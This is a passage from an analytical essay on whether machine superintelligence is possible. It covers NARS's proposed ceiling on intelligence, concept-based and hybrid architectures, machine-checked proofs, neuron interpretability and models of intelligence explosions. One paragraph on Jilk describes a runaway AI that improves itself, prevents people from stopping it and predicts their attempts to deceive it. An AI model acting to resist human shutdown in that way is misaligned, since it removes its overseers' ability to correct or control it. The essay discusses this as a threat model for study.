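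Wang, Liu and Dougherty assume for the sake of argument that someone could construct S(t), the total score a system would get at time t on a wide range of problems. They measure intelligence by S′(t), the rate at which S is rising, although most people would call the system with the higher S more intelligent. If S were the measure, they say, a pocket calculator would count as intelligent in its own domain, even though it never learns anything.

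They find a trace of the same idea in IQ, which was originally a child's mental age divided by actual age, times 100. A ten-year-old who performs like a typical twelve-year-old scores 120. Since children start life with similar abilities, a child who can do more at ten has learned faster. Machines can start with very different abilities, so a high test score is weak evidence of how fast a machine learns.

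Wang, Liu and Dougherty use "intelligence" only for the mechanism that learns, not for the beliefs and skills it acquires. By their definition, a machine reaches the human level when its mechanism works like ours, regardless of how much it knows. To exceed that level, it would need a completely different way of thinking that was better at adapting. They don't rule this out, but they have seen no solid evidence for it, and they hypothesize that intelligence has an upper bound "not much higher than the human-level".

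They also criticise the common inference that, since there are minds below ours, there must be minds far above ours. They think people who make it confuse better mechanisms with greater knowledge and skill. The criticism is fair, because someone who learns chess becomes more capable without acquiring a new way of thinking. But it weakens only one argument for higher levels, and gives no reason to think evolution happened to stop near the top.

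### Four kinds of growth

The same paper describes four ways in which ability might change over time. In the table, the first system always scores 120. The second starts at zero and halves its distance from a limit of 200 every five years. The third starts at zero and gains 10 points a year, and the fourth starts at 1 and doubles every five years. (The numbers are invented.)

| Growth of ability | After 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years |
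|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Approaching a bound | 100 | 150 | 188 | 199.8 |
| Steady and unbounded | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| Exponential | 2 | 4 | 16 | 1,024 |

Each system is the most capable at one of these dates, so you can't tell from a single comparison of scores which one learns best. Wang, Liu and Dougherty put traditional programs in the first group, most machine learning algorithms in the second, and NARS and many other AGI projects in the third. They think nobody can build a system in the fourth group, where the rate of learning grows exponentially.

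Their main reason is that none of the evidence people offer for exponential growth concerns a single system that improved itself. They add that a program gains no special advantage by rewriting its own code, because changing its data can have the same effect. Trying many new mechanisms and keeping the best would take too much time and memory, and a bad change could be fatal. That risk is smaller for software than for animals, since a program can test a change on a copy.

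The four types also don't cover every possibility. A system that gained 10 points in its first year, 20 in its second, 30 in its third, and so on would have 12,750 points after 50 years, although its growth would not be exponential. An argument against exponential growth therefore doesn't show that growth must be steady.

Steady growth is enough for abilities far beyond any person's. If someone gains 10 points a year over a 40-year career, they finish with 400. A machine that learns at the same rate for a thousand years finishes with 10,000. Wang, Liu and Dougherty accept this. They expect an AGI to surpass people in total score but not on every task, because it may lack the right senses, body or experience. Engineers could fill many of those gaps, and a system can be strongly superintelligent despite a few exceptions. So the paper's conclusion that AGI will be at roughly the human level,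 "neither higher nor lower", does not rule out strong superintelligence.

Growth on a fixed computer can't be unbounded. NARS has limited memory and has to forget, so its score would eventually level off unless somebody kept adding hardware.

### Design or definition

If intelligence is S′, a faster computer can increase it. If processing speed is all that limits how quickly a NARS system learns, there is no ceiling near the human level. On a computer 1,000 times faster, the system would gain 10,000 points a year instead of 10, and by this measure would be 1,000 times as intelligent as the person in the example.

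The ceiling comes only from the second measure that Wang, Liu and Dougherty use. They compare the level of intelligence to membership of a fuzzy concept, which is a number from 0 to 1 for how well something fits the concept. A man of 175 centimetres might count as tall to degree 0.5, while men of 200 and 230 centimetres might both count as tall to degree 1. In the same way, a machine and a person might both fit the concept "intelligent" almost perfectly, even if one learned thousands of times faster than the other.

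The architecture adds little support for a ceiling at the human level, since nothing in NARS's formulas for evidence refers to that level. NARS will not learn a different mechanism, because its mechanism is fixed, but other designers could still invent a better one. There may also be plenty of room for improvement within the existing design. With the same rules of inference, a version of NARS that usually prioritized the useful belief would learn much faster than one that chose almost at random. Nobody knows how much faster the best version would be.

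Wang, Liu and Dougherty also conclude that people will always understand in principle how such a machine works, because people specified its mechanism. This is true of the mechanism, but people may not understand the machine's ideas. Someone who knew exactly how brains learn could still fail to follow a lecture on an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. Wang, Liu and Dougherty say in the same paper that knowing NARS's design is not enough to predict accurately how it will handle a task, because that also depends on its experience. A goal that NARS derives can even suppress the goal it came from.

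Peter Voss also bases his architecture on concepts, but he proposes no ceiling. He told Intel's podcast InTechnology that an AGI could learn almost any human skill "and, of course, many more". His main reason is that people are not very good at rational thinking, which he calls an evolutionary afterthought, so a machine could learn to avoid human fallacies. He also stresses metacognition, the ability to monitor and direct one's own thinking. Work on a cognitive test in South Africa convinced him that metacognition predicts general intelligence better than anything else. Voss and Jovanović add that a machine could control states such as confusion and boredom much better than people can.

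In *On Human Intelligence*, Voss (2016) says that highly abstract concepts and reasoning in language make human intelligence special. He adds that people could inspect an artificial mind's data and algorithms, connect it directly to databases and programs, and merge several "brains" into one.

These are plausible reasons to expect machines to be superior in degree. A machine that made fewer mistakes and had more facts available would reach better conclusions, but people could still follow its reasoning. Voss names none of the "many more" skills, and the development plan he published with Jovanović stops at human-level AGI. He and Wang both expect machines to do more than people, and they differ mostly over whether to call that greater intelligence.

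### Why runaway improvement may need concepts

Jilk (2017), in *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence*, argues that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would require concepts and language much like ours. In the explosion he describes, each machine improves itself or builds a more intelligent successor, needs no human help and can prevent people from stopping it.

Jilk has in mind a human faculty that joins words, which are separate symbols, to memories of experience, which are graded and overlap. Seeing a bank may bring to mind the word "bank", then "mortgage", then the need to move money into an account. The connections work in both directions, so hearing the word can also call up an image of the building. People can use concepts to imagine what would happen if they acted, or reason with the words alone. Jilk thinks purely symbolic programs such as Cyc, a large collection of hand-written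 common-sense facts, lack this faculty because their symbols connect only to one another.

To build a better computer, a machine needs knowledge of physics and engineering, which people have recorded mostly in words, diagrams and tools. Jilk gives the example of the speed of light. A program can easily store the number, but to use it in a new invention, the program has to know what light is, recognise it in both a fire and a reflection, and understand the instruments that measure it. Each explanation uses other words that the program would also have to understand.

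Without concepts, the machine would have to rediscover much of human knowledge. People took about 100,000 years to get from modern mental abilities to the verge of AI. Jilk expects a machine to be faster, but it would still have to find and refine minerals and make tools before it could make a transistor. If it tried to improve only its software, it would be limited to the hardware people had given it or that it could reach over the internet.

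The machine would also need concepts to protect itself, because it would have to predict what people might do to stop it, including how they might deceive it. Jilk gives the example of the Second World War, when the Allies hid the fact that they had broken Germany's Enigma code.

Jilk's claim covers only a runaway process, not a superintelligence that people build directly, and he can't exclude a lucky shortcut to the necessary knowledge. Language models raise a harder problem. He wrote in 2017 that no AI had this faculty, but today's models can draw on an enormous amount of human writing to prove new theorems. Either they have acquired much of the faculty from text, or a machine can use human knowledge without it. The second would undermine his main premise.

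If Jilk is right, part of a runaway superintelligence would think in a way we could recognise. Before building a successor, it would ask whether the successor would share its values or destroy it, as people now ask about AI. But he allows that this part could be one module among several, and that the rest of the system might not act on its conclusions. His thesis also sets no upper limit on such a mind, because it requires the machine to understand our concepts but doesn't require us to be able to understand all of the machine's. Parents, similarly, understand their young children's ideas, though the children don't understand all of theirs.

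### Whether concepts set a limit of their own

A concept-based system can't run short of possible concepts. Even if it starts with 1,000 and can only join them in pairs, two rounds of joining give about 125 billion. But its rules for combining concepts might be unable to express some important idea, and more time wouldn't fix that.

Genewein and colleagues argue that built-in assumptions help AI systems in general learn from less data but typically limit how well they can eventually do, and that more computing power can't remove that limit. For example, a program that treats every trend as a straight line can learn a trend from two points, but will never correctly describe a curve. Such a limit would not be a ceiling on intelligence, because the system's makers could add new rules or choose a different design. It is unsettled whether any set of rules could cover everything understandable,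 and people face the same question about their own minds.

Neil Lawrence argues that a narrow channel of communication forces people to form deep models. If he is right, machines may form poorer concepts than people do, because their channels are much wider. He calls the ratio of a mind's internal processing to its input and output its embodiment factor, which is high for people. Someone who can send a colleague only ten words about a three-hour meeting must work out what mattered and what the colleague already knows, which would be unnecessary if they could send the whole recording.

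A rough calculation shows how large the difference can be. At 10 bits a word, a person who reads 250 words a minute receives about 40 bits a second. If the brain's synapses pass on 10^14 signals a second, that is more than two trillion signals for every bit read. A 2-gigahertz processor that performs one operation per cycle and has a one-gigabit connection performs two operations for every bit the connection can deliver.

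But the ratio depends on what the machine is doing. A language model that uses 100 billion weights performs about 200 billion operations for each word or part of a word, or about 20 billion per bit on the same assumption. That is much closer to the brain's figure than to the simple processor's. Designers can also create pressure to abstract by limiting a system's memory. NARS cannot keep every observation of every robin, so a general belief about birds is useful. Lawrence has identified one reason why people form abstractions, but machines could form them for other reasons.

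### The abstraction barrier

Today's language models get most of their abstractions from people, and so might be unable to go beyond them. Genewein and colleagues call this possible obstacle the abstraction barrier and credit the idea to Alexander Lerchner, a co-author. If the barrier is real, a model could recombine human concepts with superhuman speed and memory but couldn't form fundamentally new ones, so it would be superior to people only in degree.

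They give the example of a model trained on as much text as today's models, all of it written before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. To get further, it would have to form concepts from raw observations, as people did over thousands of years.

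The example is less damaging than it first appears, because no single person from that period could have worked out general relativity from books either. The imaginary model lacks the telescopes, laboratories and centuries of mutual correction that later scientists had. A fairer test would give it instruments and let it experiment. The AI proofs of 2026 show that models can produce important new ideas, at least in mathematics. But those proofs started from human definitions, so they don't show that a model could discover a concept like force from measurements alone.

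Lerchner also expects a barrier for a philosophical reason. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), he argues that physics alone does not make a process a computation with symbols. The voltage in a circuit varies continuously, and it represents a 0 or a 1 only because someone has divided the range in two. The LessWrong post *computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy* explains that, on this view, the division must come from an agent that already has experiences and concepts.

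This argument would apply to every digital computer, including one that ran NARS with cameras and a robot arm. But a machine doesn't need experiences to form useful categories. Suppose a program groups an engine's sounds without labels and finds that one group usually comes before a breakdown. That category improves the program's predictions whether or not the program understands it in Lerchner's sense. His argument may bear on whether machines can be conscious, but it gives little reason to think they can't discover useful categories.

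Concept-based designs are meant to overcome the barrier by forming and revising concepts from experience, but they have not yet been shown to discover anything like a new scientific concept. If they succeeded, experiments would slow their progress, since a new concept about the physical world is useful only if its predictions hold. Genewein and colleagues think self-improvement might then proceed at the pace of experiments. They add that large groups of AGIs might become superintelligent even if the barrier kept each member near the human level.

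### One design with 1,000 times the resources

The NARS memory in the earlier example holds 10,000 beliefs about 1,000 concepts, and 190,000 pairs of those beliefs share a concept. A system that performs 1,000 inference steps a second could consider every pair once in just over three minutes.

With 1,000 times more memory and speed but the same program, the system could store 10 million beliefs and perform a million steps a second. If those beliefs cover 100,000 concepts and each concept appears in 200 beliefs, there are about 2 billion pairs of beliefs that share a concept, and going through them takes 33 minutes. The larger system holds far more knowledge but needs longer to consider all of it, so good priorities matter even more.

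| | Original system | 1,000 times the resources |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs in memory | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Time to do a year of the original's reasoning | 1 year | Under 9 hours |
| Steps ahead it can search in 1,000 seconds, with 10 options at each step | 6 | 9 |
| Confidence from 9 units of evidence (k = 1) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Grammar, inference rules and control mechanism | Fixed | The same |

Thinking longer produces no new observations, so confidence stays the same. It would rise to 0.9999 with 9,000 units of evidence, but the system would first have to collect them. If Lawrence is right, extra memory might even do some harm by reducing the need to summarise particular cases in general concepts.

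The larger system is superior to the original only in degree. Given 1,000 times longer and enough external storage, the original could carry out the same steps in the same order and reach the same conclusions. Each step combines one task with one belief, so none requires the system to consider thousands of ideas at once. *the super is in the equipment not the intelligence*, a post on the EA Forum, calls a system like this "super-equipped" rather than superintelligent. If the design could form ideas that no person could ever understand, that ability would come from its mechanism, so the original could eventually form them too.

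Superiority in degree could still be enough for strong superintelligence. DeepMind's bar requires a machine to outdo more than 100,000 years of expert work in a year or less. If the original system worked as well and as fast as one expert, the faster version would do 1,000 years of work in a year, less than 1% of that amount. Matching the experts' labour would take more than a hundred copies, and they would still fall short on any task that they couldn't divide up or that involved much waiting.

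## How far symbolic and hybrid systems have got

A symbolic system can in principle carry out any computation, so no theorem rules out a superintelligent one. But it would need an enormous amount of knowledge and a way to find the right piece of it quickly, and both have taken a lot of resources since the 1970s.

### Expert systems and Cyc

An expert system applies a specialist's if-then rules to new cases. Researchers at Stanford University built one of the best known, MYCIN, to choose treatments for serious bacterial infections. They got its rules, about 500 of them, largely by questioning doctors. In a test published in 1979, outside specialists rated treatments for meningitis chosen by MYCIN and by Stanford doctors, without knowing which were MYCIN's. They rated MYCIN's choices acceptable 65% of the time, and those of the best-scoring doctor 62.5%. But MYCIN's rules covered only infections,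 and hospitals never used it routinely.

Companies had more success with expert systems. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to work out which parts each customer's order needed. XCON grew from fewer than 1,000 rules to more than 10,000, and staff had to keep rewriting them as the products changed. With ten times as many rules, there are about a hundred times as many pairs that might conflict.

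Doug Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give machines the common sense that expert systems lacked. His team wrote down facts such as "a daughter is a child" and "people love their children" in a logical language, so that a program could combine them. From these two facts and the fact that people smile when they see someone they love, Cyc can conclude that you would smile if you saw your daughter. According to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, Cyc now holds more than 25 million such statements and has contributed to a variety of AI projects. If each statement took ten minutes to write and check, they would add up to about 2,000 years of full-time work.

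Besides the labour, exceptions to the rules were a difficulty. The rule that people love their children, for example, is false for some people. A rule with many exceptions either gives wrong answers or needs further rules to cover them. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling thinks that turning common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea". Cyc showed that a machine can draw sensible conclusions from millions of explicit statements. Lenat had hoped that a large enough collection would let it learn most new knowledge by itself, but it did not reach that point.

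### What Soar and NARS have done

Even a system with all the right rules has to find the ones that apply. Suppose a rule has three conditions and the system has 1,000 facts in working memory. In the worst case, it would have to try a billion combinations of facts for that rule alone. Programmers avoid most of this work with an algorithm called Rete, which stores partial matches and updates them only when a fact changes.

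Learning can make the problem worse. A rule that Soar learns saves time when it applies, but Soar has to check it for a match in every cycle, so learning many rules could make the system slower. In 1995 the computer scientist Robert Doorenbos showed that a better version of Rete kept Soar programs fast with more than 100,000 learned rules. This made matching fast enough for many purposes, though some rules still take a lot of computation to match.

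In Soar's best-known demonstration, in 1997, a program called TacAir-Soar flew more than 700 simulated missions in a two-day American military exercise. It followed orders, talked to other pilots and adapted to events, but people had written its roughly 5,200 rules, which were all about military flying. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (Rathi, 2022) describes symbolic architectures such as Soar as typically weak in learning, creativity and some types of memory. Later versions of Soar can remember past episodes and learn from rewards, which answers part of the criticism.

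NARS gets its knowledge from experience, so it should not need a large team of programmers. It has learned to play simple video games such as Pong and to balance a pole on a moving cart. Its developers have also connected it to neural networks that recognise vehicles and pedestrians, so that it can reason about traffic. These examples show learning with little knowledge and time, but the tasks are tiny compared with writing a large program or proving a new theorem. Nobody has shown that NARS keeps choosing useful beliefs when it has billions of them.

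### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton drew a general conclusion from failures like these. Researchers repeatedly build human knowledge into their programs, he argued, which helps at first. But as computers get cheaper, general methods that use vast amounts of computing for search and learning overtake those programs. Deep Blue, for instance, beat the world chess champion in 1997 mainly by searching through enormous numbers of positions. Sutton told Nature, in the article that Scientific American reprinted, that the lesson still holds and that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

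However, a system can be symbolic without depending on much handwritten knowledge. Deep Blue's search was symbolic, since it generated legal moves from exact rules. Stockfish, the best chess program today, uses a neural network to judge positions but still searches a tree of legal moves. Chess programmers removed most of the strategic advice they had written into their programs but kept the rules of the game. Sutton's examples are therefore much better evidence against rules of thumb than against exact rules.

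Structure can also reduce the amount of data a system needs. Jiayuan Mao, who works on concept-based agents, tested systems on questions about pictures, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. A neural network needed 700,000 examples to answer 99% of the questions correctly. Mao's hybrid, which uses a network to recognise the objects and a symbolic program to reason about their positions, needed only a tenth as many. With 7,000 examples it still got 92% right. Needing fewer examples matters most in fields like robotics, where each one takes time to collect. But the hybrid had an advantage in this test, because a few colours, shapes and positions were enough to describe every picture, which is rarely true of the real world.

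Most researchers seem to side with the advocates of structure. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to match or surpass human intelligence. The vast majority said no, and most thought that AI would need to rely heavily on symbolic methods. In the same survey, about three-quarters of the 475 respondents thought that simply scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

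The survey is weak evidence about superintelligence. Members chose whether to respond, many of them had spent their careers on methods other than neural networks, and they answered before the AI proofs of 2026. It is also unclear what "alone" means. A language model that writes a Python program and runs it is using symbolic machinery, even if nobody built any into the model. Two people who expect the same machines could give opposite answers if only one of them counts that as a hybrid.

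### How a network and a checker work together

The hybrids with the most impressive results in 2026 write mathematical proofs. Many of them use Lean, a language for stating theorems and proofs so precisely that a small program, called the kernel, can check every step. The process usually goes like this:

1. A person or a neural network states the theorem in Lean.
2. The network proposes a proof.
3. Lean translates the proof into elementary steps, and the kernel checks that each one follows from the rules of logic.
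4. If a step fails, the network gets an error message and tries again.
5. If every step passes, the theorem is available for use in later proofs.

Suppose the theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even. The network writes the numbers as 2a and 2b and gives their sum as 2ab. Lean can't establish that 2a + 2b equals 2ab, so it rejects the proof. The network then tries 2(a + b), which Lean accepts. Lean can check the proof without any information about what even numbers are used for or why the theorem matters.

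The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a model's tendency to make things up does no harm here, because the checker rejects any invalid proof. A network that succeeds 1% of the time would have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one correct proof in 500 independent attempts, and the checker would identify it. But checking can't supply a key idea that the network has no chance of producing.

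Anthropic used this method to check the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles published in 1995. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of copies of the company's model Claude translated a simplified version of Wiles's argument into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, and the finished proof used 29,500 intermediate theorems. A proof that long needs a checker to be trusted, because even if each theorem had a 99.9% chance of being right, and errors were independent, the chance that all of them were right would be less than one in six trillion.

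The first attempts failed even with Lean, because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating well. The agents succeeded after they began using a platform that kept a graph of the theorems still to prove and how they depended on each other. The graph was another symbolic structure, and it served as a shared memory. A person also occasionally told the agents which part to do first.

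This hybrid needs both the neural network, Claude, to write the proof and the checker, Lean, to verify it. Lean could have verified such a proof years earlier if someone had written one, but it had no practical way to find one by itself. Without Lean, nobody would have had good reason to trust all 13 million lines of Claude's proof.

### Proofs about software

The same division of work applies to software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs had previously taken experts years.

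The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can only find a crash on an input it tries, and the number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits. The researchers turned each test into a statement that the program will finish normally on every one of those inputs, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude then wrote the proofs, and that the kernel of Rocq, a proof system similar to Lean, checked them. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 points where a test enters a library.

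The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. One, in a widely used library for reading structured text, let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

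A checked proof guarantees only what its specification states. The researchers modelled each program as running on its own, with a fixed amount of memory, on one type of processor under Linux. The proofs don't cover faulty hardware or programs that do several things at once, and a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easy to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make.

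Mathematics has the same problem. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI published with its papers in October 2026 did not state the theorem claimed in the paper. The checker could not detect the mismatch because it did not have the paper. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic avoided this by using a second program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Lean's main public library.

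Many subjects have no exact specification. Nobody can write down what makes a peace treaty wise or a diagnosis reasonable in a form that a kernel could check. Translation into a formal language can also go wrong. In an early attempt to connect a language model to Cyc, Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date into Cyc's language. The result looked right, but it implied that the date was touching the object. Today's models translate far better, but a checker can't verify that a translation captures what someone meant.

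So a hybrid could become strongly superintelligent, but the checker would make it reliable only where exact rules exist. Elsewhere it would depend on the network's judgement and slower tests, such as experiments. Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks a hybrid needs a "conductor" that decides when to use each part. He thinks a conductor able to handle any subject would amount to AGI. If he is right, combining the two methods does not avoid the problem of building general intelligence.

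Some designers still want explicit concepts at the centre of the whole system. *Neuro-Symbolic Strong-AI Robots with Closed Knowledge Assumption* (Majkić, 2026) proposes robots that use neural networks for speech and vision and a logic of concepts for reasoning. In this logic, each statement is true, false, unknown or inconsistent. A robot starts with almost everything unknown and fills in values through experience and deduction. It can hold contradictory reports without drawing absurd conclusions. The design is theoretical and has no record comparable to that of the proof systems.

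### Concepts inside neural networks

The case for concept-based architectures is weaker if neural networks form concepts without being designed to. Until recently, researchers doubted that individual units in a network had clear meanings. One unit in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few units stores unrelated concepts in the same units.

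In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies how networks work, argues that researchers misread this evidence. His new explanation of the famous unit is that it was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. He also thinks units acquire new uses by extending old ones. A unit that at first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

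Cammarata and his colleagues examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. They considered each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, as two halves. They estimate that about 90% of these halves have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in an earlier model. He calls the new audits preliminary, and the figures depend on how weak a response must be to be ignored and on what counts as one function.

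In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested a related claim by looking at what each neuron does to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds to text about two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the Bible, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

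They also switched neurons off to see how models store facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to that fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they found that single neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need training. The concepts therefore affect what a model does and are not just researchers' labels.

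Understanding single neurons is still far from understanding a model. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word or part of a word to predict almost as well as they do with all of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. Someone tracing a larger model's answer would have many more neurons to follow, even if each one had a clear meaning.

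Having concepts also doesn't make a network a symbolic reasoner. "Anna hired Ben" and "Ben hired Anna" involve the same three concepts, so a list of active concepts can't distinguish them. A symbolic system records who did what in the structure of the statement, and its rules apply whatever the names are. A language model usually gets such sentences right too, but through patterns across many units, and its answers can change with unfamiliar names. Its facts are also spread over many neurons, so no one can correct a factual error by editing one line.

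Cammarata's figures don't show whether networks have concepts that people lack. Researchers count a neuron as understood when they can describe what it does, so their method works best for concepts that people already have. The unexplained 2–4% might be noise or include something new. Mao hopes that hybrids will eventually invent their own symbols, much as physicists arrived at the idea of mass, and then teach them to us. If people could learn those ideas, the machines would still be superior only in degree.

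## How far self-improvement could carry a system

Whether strong superintelligence is possible is a separate question from how quickly it would come. A system might become strongly superintelligent by improving a little every year for a thousand years, and a month of explosive improvement might stop far short of that. Self-improvement mainly affects speed, but it also affects what is possible in practice, because people may be unable to design a superintelligence without help from machines.

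### Good's argument

I. J. Good's argument of 1965 has four steps. He left the last one implicit, as the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine.
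4. The new machine could design a better one still, and so on.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. But no single person designs an advanced computer, so a machine could be better at design than any individual engineer and still do worse than a company of thousands. Enough copies of the machine might match the company.

Good's argument also doesn't establish how large each improvement would be. Suppose the first machine scores 100 and each successor gains half as much as the one before, starting with 10, 5 and 2.5. The improvements never stop, but no machine reaches 120. If the nth gain is instead 10/n, giving 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5, the machines eventually pass any given score, though very slowly. The first two gains are the same in both cases. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions, early measurements can't confirm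 or rule out an explosion.

### A simple model of growth

Researchers often model self-improvement with a single equation:

rate of growth = A^r

Here A is the system's ability, and r measures how much an increase in ability speeds up further improvement. If r is 1, a system with twice the ability improves twice as fast. The table shows three systems that each start with an ability of 1.

| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
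|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of doubled ability on the rate of growth | 1.4 times | 2 times | 2.3 times |
| Ability after 3 time units | 6.3 | 20 | 98 |
| Ability after 4 | 9 | 55 | 3,125 |
| Ability after 5 | 12 | 148 | Infinite |
| Time to reach 1,000 | 61 | 6.9 | 3.7 |

When r is 1.2, ability at time t is 1/(1 − t/5)^5, which grows without limit as t approaches 5. Any r above 1 produces unlimited growth within a finite time. Wang, Liu and Dougherty, who expect steady growth from systems like NARS, in effect assume that r is 0.

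All three systems pass 1,000 and would pass any other level too. In this model, r affects how long superintelligence takes but not whether it is possible.

Ord explains how r could depend on the economics of research. In this version A is the efficiency with which AI uses computing power, so doubling A lets the same computers do twice as much research. Two effects reduce the benefit. Researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number multiplies progress by only 2^λ, where λ is at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find, so each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β if the amount of labour stays the same. Together they give

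r = 1 + λ − β

If λ is 0.5, r is 0.5 when β is 1 and 1.2 when β is 0.3. Percentage growth speeds up if the extra AI labour outweighs the extra difficulty. Strictly, this describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. Ord treats it as a rough lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

### Whether research gets harder too quickly

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that research gets harder as it advances, because people find the easier ideas first. The best-known evidence comes from computer chips, where economists led by Nicholas Bloom found that doubling chip density every two years took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. An r above 1 produces hyperbolic growth, and Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad when they call it a strong assumption that such growth would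 be sustained.

The chip figures are weaker evidence against an explosion than they first appear. Over those 43 years, density doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers doubled about four times. If AI had been doing the research, and each doubling in density had also doubled the amount of AI labour, labour would have grown much faster than the work required. On these figures β is about a fifth of λ, so r would be above 1.

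However, better chips also needed more expensive factories, and extra thinking can't quickly replace a factory. Thorstad's argument is strongest where money, equipment and experiments have to grow along with labour. Doubling the number of AI researchers would achieve little if they all had to wait for the same machines.

### Why growth leaves the curve

No real machine's intelligence will become infinite after five time units, and Ord isn't sure anyone in the field thinks otherwise. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a real system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and proves that ability can become infinite only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

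The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example in 1985. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling in speed takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until its speed becomes infinite after four years.

Now suppose that each new generation of chips takes at least a month to make. After four years the computers are 64 times faster than at the start, and their speed then doubles every month. After five years they are about 260,000 times faster than at the start. This growth is exponential, so their speed never becomes infinite.

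Real generation times vary widely. Ord estimates that designing a new technology for printing chips takes decades, improving a model's main training takes months, and rewriting the software around a model can take seconds. The fastest cycles change only a small part of the system, so they probably run out of improvements quickly. Ord therefore thinks growth during an explosion might speed up as AI replaces human researchers and shortens the cycle, continue at a fast exponential rate once the cycle can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

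Some measures of ability can become infinite while the ability itself remains limited. A system that gets 99% of its tasks right fails about once in 100 tasks, and one that gets 99.9% right fails about once in 1,000. At 100%, the average number of tasks between failures is infinite, but the system has only mastered those tasks and might still be unable to learn a new subject.

### Where an explosion could stop

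Growth levels off when a system runs out of room to improve. Suppose that r is 1, but that growth slows as ability approaches 100. In the standard equation for this, the rate of growth is A × (1 − A/100). Ability is then 60 after five time units instead of 148, and 99.6 after ten instead of about 22,000. Ord lists several limits that could play this role:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments, and would lose a game in which its opponent had a large enough advantage.
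- **Resources.** The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- **Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **Algorithms.** The best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than some other program that uses the same computing power.
- **Training data.** Much of what people know is missing from the data, especially skills that are hard to put into words.
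- **The starting system.** The first AI to improve itself may have weaknesses that stop the process before it reaches any of the other limits.

An intelligence explosion stops at the first limit the system can't get past, which could be well below the theoretical maximum. For example, an AI that is excellent at refining neural networks but can't invent an alternative to them might improve rapidly until it was close to the best possible network, and then stop. A better kind of program might still exist, and if people or a different AI found it later, growth could start again.

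Two explosions could therefore end at very different levels, and neither would necessarily produce a perfectly rational or all-knowing machine. Strong superintelligence would still be possible, because physical limits lie so far above the brain that a machine could stop well below them and still meet the DeepMind bar. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody knows when such obstacles would begin to slow the automation of AI research.

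### Chollet's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

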